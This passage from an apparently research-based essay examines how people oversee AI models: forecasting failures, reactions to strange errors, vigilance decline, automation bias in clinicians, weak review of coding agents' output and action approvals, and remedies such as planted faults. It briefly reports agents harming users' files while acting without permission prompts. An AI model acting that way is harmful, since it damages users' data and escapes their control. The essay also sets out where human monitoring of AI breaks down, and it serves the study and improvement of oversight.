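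The evidence for the second conclusion is more direct, because the Morgan experiment changed the presentation while keeping the AI's performance fixed. The first conclusion rests partly on participants' forecasts about other people, which predicted actual performance much better than the forecasts about ChatGPT did. But those participants knew they were forecasting people. A cleaner test would compare forecasts for two equally accurate models, only one of which failed where people do. Neither Dreyfuss and Raux nor Vafa and colleagues ran this test.

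Both studies also used models that are now old. Dreyfuss and Raux stress that their figures for ChatGPT don't describe the best models, even those of early 2025. People may well keep projecting human difficulty onto newer models, although Vafa and colleagues expect that people's inferences could change as they come to know language models better. Researchers have to measure how closely errors follow human difficulty for each new model. On the grid puzzles described earlier, human difficulty accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in recent models' success. An overseer would be right to expect somewhat more failures where people struggle, but would still often be surprised.

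### Learning a pattern that isn't human

An overseer might also learn a model's pattern of errors, however strange it is. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) use the example of a calculator in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* to point out that a system doesn't have to be human-like to be predictable. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 bear on whether people can learn such patterns from experience or instruction, though they used scripted, older or simpler systems rather than the leading models.

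Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied how experience with an AI changes people's expectations of it. In their study, 240 people worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten items of each task and saw the correct answer after each one. They also repeatedly estimated how likely the AI was to get the next item right.

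The researchers compared these reports with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For a run of right and wrong answers, the rule gives:

change in belief = (result − current belief) / (n + t)

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and t counts the answers seen so far. The starting belief's firmness, n, is a number of imagined earlier answers. Someone who starts at 70% with an n of 9 should drop by 7 percentage points after a first failure, since (0 − 0.7) / (9 + 1) = −0.07. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required. Biswas and colleagues had worked out each person's n by asking how one right or wrong answer would change their mind, so participants updated more slowly than their own answers implied.

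Participants also carried beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher that someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. That standard is strict, because a system's performance on one task is often some evidence of how it will do on another. But this evidence can easily mislead when a model's abilities are uneven. A reviewer who has just watched a model excel at picture tasks will probably start out too confident about its grammar.

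The assistant's errors were random within each task, so participants could learn only how often it failed. Learning which questions it fails is presumably harder. People also learn only from the tasks they give a model. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic theory paper, points out that cautious users may never give a model the tasks that would reveal its new abilities. Dreyfuss and Raux's theory similarly implies that someone who gives an AI no tasks gets no evidence against a low opinion of it, even if that opinion is wrong.

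People might learn where a model fails more quickly if they are taught. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) taught users short descriptions of the questions a model tends to get wrong, but the lessons did not make them more accurate when they answered questions with a language model's help. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) revisited this approach. Stringham and colleagues suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because a person who knows the model will probably fail may still use it if she can't answer the question herself. They instead measured whether people could tell when GPT-3.5-turbo would fail.

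After the lessons, 18 of 20 participants made more accurate forecasts, and the average improvement was large. But the results varied greatly by subject. The share of correct forecasts rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions that didn't fit. Some participants were right only a quarter of the time even after the lessons. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. All of them received the lessons and saw the same 20 questions before and after, so seeing the questions twice may explain part of the gain.

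Teaching people to predict a model's failures also requires failures that follow a pattern. Stringham and colleagues propose judging a group of similar questions by its coverage, the share of all the model's errors that fall within it, and by its error ratio, the number of wrong answers for every right one. They looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, where the model got at least a third of the questions wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%. A GPT-4o user would have less to memorize but would learn to anticipate a much smaller share of the model's errors.

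Today's best models may pose a different version of this problem. On the exam of easy questions described earlier, most wrong answers were errors of visual perception, so a warning about images would have high coverage. But the best of those models get most visual questions right, so the error ratio would be low, and an overseer who followed the warning would spend most of her time checking correct answers.

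A system can also do the matching for its users by attaching a warning to each case. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 people, most of whom had an AI's help in guessing whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was a conventional prediction program that was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a second, simpler program on the AI's mistakes and used it to sort the people whose incomes were being guessed into groups on which the AI did well or badly. Some participants saw the AI's accuracy for similar people next to each prediction, and others saw its confidence. Both kinds of information helped participants tell when to follow the AI, and accuracy for similar people seemed to help slightly more. Participants couldn't rely on the accuracy figure alone, because the researchers had chosen the cases so that it was misleadingly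 high for half of the AI's wrong predictions.

Predicting where a model will fail is easier when its input is a table of facts about a person's job and education than when it is an open-ended question to a chatbot. The two football problems given to Llama-2 would have looked similar to almost any reader, but the model solved only one.

An assessor can run a small version of these experiments with the people who will oversee the model. The reviewers look at a sample of the model's past work, then predict its success on new items from the same job before seeing its answers. If their predictions drop much faster than the model's actual success as items get harder for people, they are projecting human difficulty onto the model. They should repeat the test with new items after some weeks of use, and whenever the developer replaces the model.

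## Checking whether strange errors put people on guard

A model's first bizarre mistake may put an overseer on guard, even if she can't predict where it will fail. After watching it solve a hard problem and then botch an easy one, she might stop treating it like a colleague and start reading everything it produces. If so, strange errors are a useful warning, and overseers would lose that warning if the model made human-like errors instead.

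This argument holds only if strange errors lead people to check more closely, rather than just lose trust or stop using the system. The errors must also come mainly from bad systems, since otherwise they raise false alarms.

### Trust after an easy mistake

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) ran two experiments in which people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed only easy targets for some people and only difficult targets for others. People whose aid missed easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed its help and where it missed no targets. They also began to report targets on weaker evidence, and they performed worse overall than the other group. The second experiment compared an aid that erred only on difficult trials with one that also erred on easy trials, and the results were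 similar. Whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms made little difference.

Mistakes on easy cases can also make a system seem less accurate than it is. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2022), Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues showed 225 people sentences from shoppers' descriptions of a laptop or a jacket they wanted. Each sentence was labeled "laptop" or "jacket", and participants said whether the label was correct. After 30 sentences, they estimated how many labels had been right.

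Most participants saw ten easy sentences, ten difficult ones and ten that were impossible to classify. A request for "lots of pockets and a hood" obviously describes a jacket, but "a new cheap one" could fit either category. In three groups of 45 people, everyone saw eight wrong labels, on a different kind of sentence for each group. A fourth group saw the same sentences with no wrong labels.

| Where the mistakes fell | True accuracy | Perceived accuracy |
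|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 73% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 73% | 78% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 82% |

Eight mistakes on impossible sentences lowered perceived accuracy by only 4 percentage points compared with a perfect performance, while eight on easy sentences lowered it by 16. Much of this difference is probably because people missed more of the mistakes on impossible sentences. They rejected nearly every wrong label on easy sentences but accepted most of the wrong labels on impossible ones, and some said they had agreed whenever they were in doubt.

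This is perhaps the best evidence in favour of alien errors, because it shows that a developer could make a system look better without making it more accurate, by moving the same number of errors to places where people can't recognize them. Papenmeier and colleagues therefore warn against optimizing a system for perceived accuracy, since users might overestimate it and rely on it too much. But their participants didn't know whether a person or a machine had chosen the labels, so the experiment can't show whether people judge machines differently.

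A task can also seem easy because the person has just done it. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people tried to recognize an image, received an automated aid's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. They did this 40 times and reported their trust in the aid after each attempt. When the aid failed, their trust fell slightly more if they had found the right answer on their own, but the difference was only marginally significant.

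Reactions to an error also depend on how dangerous it looks. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, simulated safety audits of a system that highlights people near railway tracks. Participants rated the system lower when it missed people in plain sight than when it missed people who were small, partly hidden or in an unusual posture, but ratings depended most on where people were in relation to the tracks. Participants had been told that the system could not assess the risk posed by a person's position and only had to detect people. Overseers may therefore be alarmed more by what an error could have caused than by what it reveals about the system's ability.

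### A chatbot that answers the wrong question

Dreyfuss and Raux's parenting-chatbot experiment tested whether strange errors also put people off using a real product, a chatbot called Dewey on the website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the one a parent asks and displays its answer, which the website's staff have checked. If the match is bad, the parent receives sound advice about something else.

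Some of these misunderstandings make more sense than others. When parents asked which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey answered one with advice on where to install the seat and another with a discussion of baby food brands. Dreyfuss and Raux asked parents how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand each question as Dewey had. They also had parents rate how useful the answers were. From these ratings they chose five pairs of real exchanges. The two answers in each pair addressed the same question and were equally useless, but one misunderstanding seemed much more reasonable than the other.

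They then recruited 905 people who had young children or were expecting one. Everyone read three useful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were the reasonable misunderstandings for about half of the participants and the unreasonable ones for the rest.

After the unreasonable answers, participants' estimates of how often Dewey was right fell 80% further than after the reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% further. At the end, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable answers, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used it. Because so few people used the chatbot, the difference in link choice is the more reliable result.

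The effect was modest in Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment. Their estimates imply that people's forecasts of ChatGPT's performance fell about 5 percentage points further when it failed one of the easiest problems rather than one of the hardest. For a human test-taker, the extra drop was about 11 points. The human estimate comes from only 114 participants, but it gives no reason to think an easy mistake alarms people more when a machine makes it.

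### A strange pattern that is easy to see

Anthis and colleagues expected a similar result in their experiment with 577 American adults, published in April 2026. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger diagrams with branches. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others saw it fail on the most complex.

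Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, knowing that a success would earn them 50 cents. The rules gave them a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a smaller difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

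The experiment doesn't rule out a small effect. The estimate is uncertain enough that failing on easy diagrams might have reduced bids by as much as two additional errors did. Participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be to them also fell slightly more after errors on easy diagrams. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five failures on easy diagrams bid less than those who saw five on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this last effect in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation.

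To explain the weak overall effect, they distinguish alignment from clarity. Alignment is how well a tool's pattern of ability matches what the user expected, and clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. A well-aligned tool becomes clear after few observations, because the user can generalize from what she already believes. A badly aligned tool can also become clear if the user gains enough experience with it or the pattern is obvious.

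Neither property requires the tool to be human-like. People rely on a calculator without hesitation because it does what they expect. In the diagram experiment, failing on simple diagrams was less human-like and less aligned with expectations than failing on complex ones. But both patterns were easy to see, because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and participants saw a summary of the results. Anthis and colleagues propose testing this explanation with errors that are random or depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in a label. They expect people to rely less on such a tool, and they expect the lack of clarity to matter more than the lack of alignment.

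This explanation could also account for the stronger reaction to Dewey. A parent who asks about car seats and gets advice about baby food has no obvious way to predict the next mismatch, but someone who sees the diagram tool fail on short chains can draw those herself. If that is right, strange errors alarm people mostly while they don't understand them, and the alarm should weaken as people learn when the model tends to fail.

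Familiarity with AI in general may also weaken the effect. In *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings*, the plan registered before the parenting experiment, Raux (2024) predicted weaker effects among people who knew AI systems well. The exploratory result about people who seldom read about AI is consistent with that prediction. Professional reviewers see many odd errors, so they may be among the people least alarmed by another one.

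### How much one strange error should count

How far an error should lower an overseer's opinion of a system depends on how much likelier that error is to come from a bad system than from a good one. Take an invented case in which 10% of systems are unfit for a job. An unfit system fails 40% of easy items and 90% of hard ones, while a fit system fails 5% of easy items and 60% of hard ones. A failure on an easy item is then 8 times likelier to come from an unfit system (40 / 5), and a failure on a hard item only 1.5 times likelier (90 / 60). If 1,000 such systems each attempt one easy item and one hard one, the results are:

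| | Unfit systems (100) | Fit systems (900) | Share of failing systems that are unfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the easy item | 40 | 45 | 40 / 85 = 47% |
| Fail the hard item | 90 | 540 | 90 / 630 = 14% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answers in terms of odds:

odds after the error = odds before the error × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely an unfit system is to make the error than a fit one. Odds of 1 to 9 that the system is unfit become 8 to 9 (a probability of 47%) after the easy failure and 1.5 to 9 (14%) after the hard one.

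The invented figures follow the pattern that Dreyfuss and Raux think people assume when they judge each other. As items get easier, failures become rare faster among strong performers than among weak ones. Common statistical models for scoring school tests also assume this. If the model's abilities follow the same pattern, an overseer is right to take a failure on an easy item very seriously.

The objection is that a model's abilities may not follow it. Suppose that fit systems have uneven abilities and 240 of the 900 fail the easy item. An easy failure is then only 1.5 times likelier to come from an unfit system, and the chance that the system is unfit rises to just 14%. An overseer who projects human difficulty onto the model may still put it at 47%. She would then be close to rejecting a system that has six chances in seven of being fit. After a second, independent error of the same kind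 she would reach 88%, although the correct figure would be 20%. (Two errors with the same cause, such as miscounting the letters in two different words, should count for little more than one.)

Dewey is a real example of such a false alarm. Users rated most of its answers as very useful. It picked the closest answer by its own measure of similarity, which is related but not identical to people's sense of similarity. An answer about baby food would therefore have been a sign of incompetence in a human adviser but not in Dewey, and participants who turned away because of it gave up a good source of advice.

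Dreyfuss and Raux nonetheless decline to call this kind of inference a mistake. Most users know very little about how a given AI works, so it may be reasonable for them to start from what they know about people. Judging the system task by task would avoid the false assumption, but users might take longer to reach a useful conclusion.

Other strange errors deserve a strong reaction. The models that built Mineault and colleagues' faulty chess application skipped an obvious check. A programming assistant that skips one such check may well skip another, so a reviewer would have good reason to look for other omissions.

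An assessor can estimate the likelihood ratio by counting how often absurd errors occur in systems already shown to be fit for similar work and in systems shown to be unfit. The assessor will usually learn more from the frequency of such errors than from a single one. Even the five best models on Humanity's First Exam got at least 2% of its easy questions wrong on a single try. At a 2% error rate, someone who asked 100 such questions would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one failure. Models probably fail less often on everyday questions than on the exam's, but even a very good model is likely to do something absurd over months of use.

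### From distrust to checking

None of these experiments shows that people caught more errors after seeing a strange one. The parenting experiment and the diagram experiment measured beliefs and willingness to use a tool. Someone who chooses articles over a chatbot, or lowers a bid, isn't checking the tool's work more carefully. The participants who bid for the diagram tool did not see what it had produced for them until the end of the study. They were also free to avoid the tool, whereas an overseer usually has to review whatever the model produces.

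Participants who went on to use the chatbot might have shown caution by asking test questions or keeping to unimportant matters. Raux planned to check for this, but confidentiality rules prevented the researchers from seeing what anyone asked.

Papenmeier and colleagues' results allow a rough check of whether strange errors make people suspicious of the rest of a system's output. Participants who saw eight absurd mistakes on easy sentences accepted 91% of the labels on difficult sentences, compared with 90% for those who saw eight mistakes on impossible sentences. On the impossible sentences, people who had seen the absurd mistakes accepted 80% of the labels, compared with 78% for people who had seen mistakes on difficult sentences. All the labels in these comparisons were correct, so the figures don't measure whether anyone would have caught a wrong one. But general suspicion should have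 led the people who saw absurd mistakes to reject more of these labels, and they didn't. They did reject the absurd labels and give the labelling as a whole a lower mark.

Suspicion did spread in Madhavan and colleagues' experiments, and it made people perform worse overall. When people report targets on weaker evidence, they normally find more of them but also raise more false alarms. Müller also cites work by Huegli and colleagues (2025) in which a detector's mistakes reduced people's performance but not their trust in it. A fall in trust is therefore a poor measure of how many errors people catch.

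Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey came closer to measuring scrutiny. Their participants supervised a technical process with a fault-diagnosis aid that failed at some point. Failures affected participants' trust, complacency and automation bias more than correct advice did. The groups differed in how long the aid had worked before it failed and in whether this was its first or second failure, so the experiment tested the effect of failure in general, not of strange failures.

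This weakens the case for alien errors, because an ordinary failure may also put people on guard if they notice it. Anthis and colleagues likewise found that bids fell as the number of errors rose, regardless of which diagrams the errors were on. If a model's errors were human-like, people would lose the extra warning that strangeness provides, but they would still be warned whenever they recognized a mistake. They would get no warning from mistakes like those on the impossible sentences, which people mostly accepted.

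In a direct test, researchers would show one group of reviewers a strange error and another group an equally serious ordinary error. Both groups would then review the same work, with some mistakes planted in it. The researchers would record how many planted mistakes each group caught, how many correct answers it rejected, and how long it spent. If the group shown the strange error caught more mistakes without rejecting more correct answers, the error would have worked as a warning. If that group just rejected more of everything, the error would have made reviewers more negative but no better at telling correct answers from mistakes.

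Madhavan and colleagues recommend telling operators specifically what an aid can and can't do. In their first experiment, people who knew that the aid sometimes missed easy targets could have looked for those themselves and followed its advice on the difficult ones.

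## Keeping watch over a system that rarely fails

Recognizing a mistake can put an overseer on guard, but she spends most of her time between mistakes. As the model improves, those stretches get longer, and it becomes harder to stay alert until the next failure.

### How watching declines

During the Second World War, British radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem by asking people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from Mackworth's research that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

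Bainbridge found it ironic that engineers who automate factories and aircraft give a task to a machine because it does it better than a person, then ask a person to make sure that the machine is doing it properly. An alarm could monitor the machine, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

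Boredom is only part of the problem, because overseers usually have other work to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulator on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target by hand, managed the fuel, and monitored a system for malfunctions. An automated routine was supposed to detect the malfunctions, and participants had to step in when it missed one. The routine caught either 88% of malfunctions or a little over half. Its detection rate stayed constant for some participants and alternated between those two levels every ten minutes for others.

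Participants caught 82% of the routine's failures when its reliability varied but only 33% when it was constant. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability varied. They could therefore see the failures, but missed more of them when other tasks competed for their attention.

Even the better routine missed about one malfunction in eight, so its failures were not rare. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman tested automation that failed only once in 30 minutes. More people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten, whether they had several tasks at once or one very simple task. People who had only the complex monitoring task did equally well early and late, so a single task can hold attention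 if it is demanding enough.

An earlier experiment had found no such problem. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) simulated air traffic control with a computer aid that occasionally failed, and people with the aid detected conflicts between aircraft about as well as people without it. The participants' only task was to monitor, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh also found little trouble under that condition.

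Together, these results suggest how an overseer comes to check less. Failures are rare, so most of her checks find nothing, but her other tasks suffer visibly when she neglects them, so she gives them more of her attention. She may then miss a failure when it comes, and a missed failure looks to her like another success. Reichenbach and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop. Checking less saves effort and seems to do no harm, which encourages her to check even less.

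Suppose a model gets 1% of its outputs wrong. An overseer who notices every error has a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 outputs. If she notices only a third of the errors, that chance rises to 72%, and the model's error rate appears to her to be about 0.33%.

### Whether "complacency" explains anything

Some researchers object to calling this decline "complacency." Dekker and Hollnagel argued in 2004 that the word merely relabels what it is supposed to explain. An investigator says that a pilot missed a failure because she was complacent, but the evidence for her complacency is that she missed it. Neville Moray, who studied how operators divide their attention, objected that even an operator who checks each instrument as often as she should will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one fails.

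A charge of complacency also requires some idea of how much monitoring is warranted. A simple rule is that a check is worth making when:

chance of an error × cost of missing it > cost of the check

If one output in 100 is wrong and each check takes two minutes, a reviewer spends an average of 200 minutes for each error she finds. Skipping the checks is sensible if a missed error takes an hour to fix, but not if it could injure a patient. We can't tell from a single missed error whether she was sensible to skip the checks.

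The objection doesn't undermine the 1993 results, since people missed most of the failures under some conditions and few under others, whatever the cause is called. But it does affect what an organization should do next, because a manager who blames complacency will probably tell reviewers to try harder, while one who blames the competing tasks will remove some of them. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) go further and apply Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to their own field's standard remedies of training, procedures, design and automation.

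### Following advice that is wrong

Automation bias can mislead an overseer even when she is looking directly at the evidence. Reichenbach and colleagues had 88 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The students had trained for about four hours to diagnose the faults themselves and had passed a test. The researchers also warned them that the aid was imperfect and told them to always cross-check it.

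At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 students followed it. Six had not looked at every reading they needed. The other five had looked at every reading that contradicted the aid, so a record of their mouse clicks would have shown a complete check, but four of them seem not to have taken in what they saw.

A review of such experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency and automation bias in both beginners and experts. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Teams were susceptible as well as individuals. An organization therefore can't assume that a warning to stay critical will be enough. The review doesn't imply that people usually follow bad advice, and most of the 88 students did not.

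Training did not fully protect physicians either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the model. Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%.

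No group in this trial worked without advice, so the gap could reflect the loss of helpful advice as well as the harm done by bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone before they saw a language model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

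In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these. They did so in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the cited sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random, so the model answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible in themselves. Still, the physicians had read and rated the sources, and this often did not stop them from abandoning a correct answer.

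Pathologists were harder to mislead in two other studies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above a threshold, first alone and then with AI advice. They gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of those, pathologists adopted the AI's error and made their own diagnosis worse.

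The lung trial is encouraging because the AI failed only about 2% of the time, which is closer to the rare failures that worried Bainbridge. But the pathologists made the diagnosis themselves, with the AI's prediction beside them, so they had more reason to look at the evidence than someone who only approves finished work.

### Reviewing coding agents

Coding agents now write and run programs with little help, so programmers often approve finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's program was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the built-in checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

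They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. Most of them had checked the program in some other way as well, but many of their checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its program ignored the refunds. Running the example supplied with the task would not necessarily have exposed this, whereas entering a charge and an equal refund would have. The researchers counted how far participants got:

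| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without passing through all these stages.) In five cases, people had the evidence in front of them but didn't understand it, rather like the students who looked at every reading and followed the aid anyway.

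Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Ratings of thoroughness were also slightly informative when compared with the same person's other ratings.

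An agent can also do damage while it works, such as by deleting files, and the finished program may not show it. Agents therefore ask for permission before some actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about these requests. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, and the difference was not statistically significant.

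Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who delegate more may also hear more about what goes wrong, in ways the survey didn't measure.

These figures are also self-reported by developers, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites eye-tracking research in which reviewers' behaviour differed from their stated intentions. However, 290 reports of agents harming users' files, analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), point to the same weakness. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to act without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

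Most of these experiments concern poor checking more than declining vigilance. Two thirds of the programs in the coding study were defective, and half of the advice was wrong in the flawed version that some physicians received in the Pakistani trial. People missed errors even though errors were common and the sessions were fairly short. These studies didn't test whether people would do worse over weeks with a model that seldom fails, but the older experiments give reason to expect it.

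### Applying this to human-like models

The classic studies varied the automation's reliability and people's workload, but none of these experiments compared human-like errors with alien ones. Their results apply to any reliable system that a busy person monitors, including a model whose errors are alien. The results are an argument against human-like errors only if, at the same error rate and workload, people check a model less, or notice fewer of its failures, when the failures are human-like.

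Human-like errors may be harder for an overseer to notice. They tend to fall on items that people find hard, and when Papenmeier and colleagues put wrong labels on sentences that were impossible to classify, participants accepted most of those labels. An overseer who notices fewer errors will think the model is more reliable than it is, and may relax sooner.

Bainbridge made a related argument in 1983. Engineers of the time listed "graceful degradation", performance that worsens gradually instead of collapsing, as an advantage of people over machines. She advised against copying it because gradual failures are harder to notice, and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Many alien errors are obvious, such as a chatbot answering a question about car seats with information about baby food. But others are hard to see. A competent programmer might never have made the simple mistake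 that caused refunds to be ignored, yet anyone who ran the wrong test would have missed it.

There is also reason to doubt the premise, because human-like errors fall where an overseer already expects them. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs and a reviewer has time to check 100. If the errors are scattered at random, she will come across two on average. If 15 of the 20 are in the 100 outputs that people find hardest, she will come across all 15 by checking those. With errors in 15% of the outputs she checks, she should find it easier to stay alert.

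But the other five errors are spread among 900 outputs that she has good reason to think are safe. Vigilance research predicts that she will do badly at catching errors this rare, one in every 180 outputs. Human-like errors could therefore improve her watch over the hard items and weaken it over the easy ones. The net effect depends on how much harm the five errors among the easy items can do.

A jagged model's varying reliability may not keep people alert the way the routine's did in the group that caught 82% of failures. That routine got worse for ten minutes at a time, long enough for participants to meet several failures close together. A model that is excellent on one question and hopeless on the next may still have a steady error rate over an afternoon, which could have the same effect as constant reliability.

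To test the premise, researchers would have to give reviewers long sessions and other work to do, and vary only whether the errors were human-like, keeping their number and seriousness the same. Until then, the vigilance studies are a reason to pay close attention to how people review a reliable model, whether or not its errors are human-like.

### Countermeasures

Varying the automation's reliability worked in the laboratory, but few organizations would make a model worse on purpose. Bainbridge warned that people would stop trusting a computer if someone artificially raised its failure rate. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

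A supervisor can show a reviewer more errors, without changing the model, by planting some in the work. The supervisor then tells the reviewer which ones she missed and removes them before they do harm. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage.

Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment suggests that one early failure can help people stay watchful. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. Of these 44 students, 2 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen no earlier failure. Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen an early failure also checked more of the necessary readings (97.4% against 92.0%).

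In the coding study, the benefit of a failure seemed to fade much faster. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. In the second half of the study, after seeing which of their earlier programs were faulty, participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36 in the first half. Practice may account for some of this improvement.

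The effects may have lasted for different lengths of time because the failures were of different kinds. People who see a program fail its checks learn to respond to failed checks, but not to doubt a program that passes. Students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis saw the alarm stay red after the repair, and so learned that a normal-looking recommendation could be wrong. If this explanation is right, planted faults should look like ordinary output, and reviewers should hear about every fault they miss.

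Planted faults also give an estimate of how many real errors reviewers overlook. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted faults, their detection rate is 70%. If they have also found 21 real errors in the same work, then:

estimated real errors = 21 / 0.70 = 30

About nine real errors would remain. With only 20 planted faults, the detection rate is uncertain (95% interval roughly 48% to 85%), so the total number of real errors could be from about 25 to 44. The calculation also assumes that the planted faults are as easy to spot as the real ones. If a supervisor plants the mistakes a tired colleague would make, but the model makes quite different ones, the estimate will be wrong. The safest source of planted faults is the model's own past errors.

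Another remedy is to give the task back to the person occasionally. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation of three 30-minute sessions. All groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. After the automation took over again, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants who had never taken over. In principle, this worked equally well when only participants who were monitoring poorly had to take over, which would take less of an organization's time.

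Someone reviewing a language model might do the equivalent by answering every tenth question before seeing the model's answer. This would also help preserve the skill she needs to judge the rest. Bainbridge recommended short periods of hands-on control for that reason, and thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training their operators.

Warnings on particular outputs can direct a reviewer's attention without requiring constant alertness. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4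 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. A green light would also mislead if the other models had made the same mistake.

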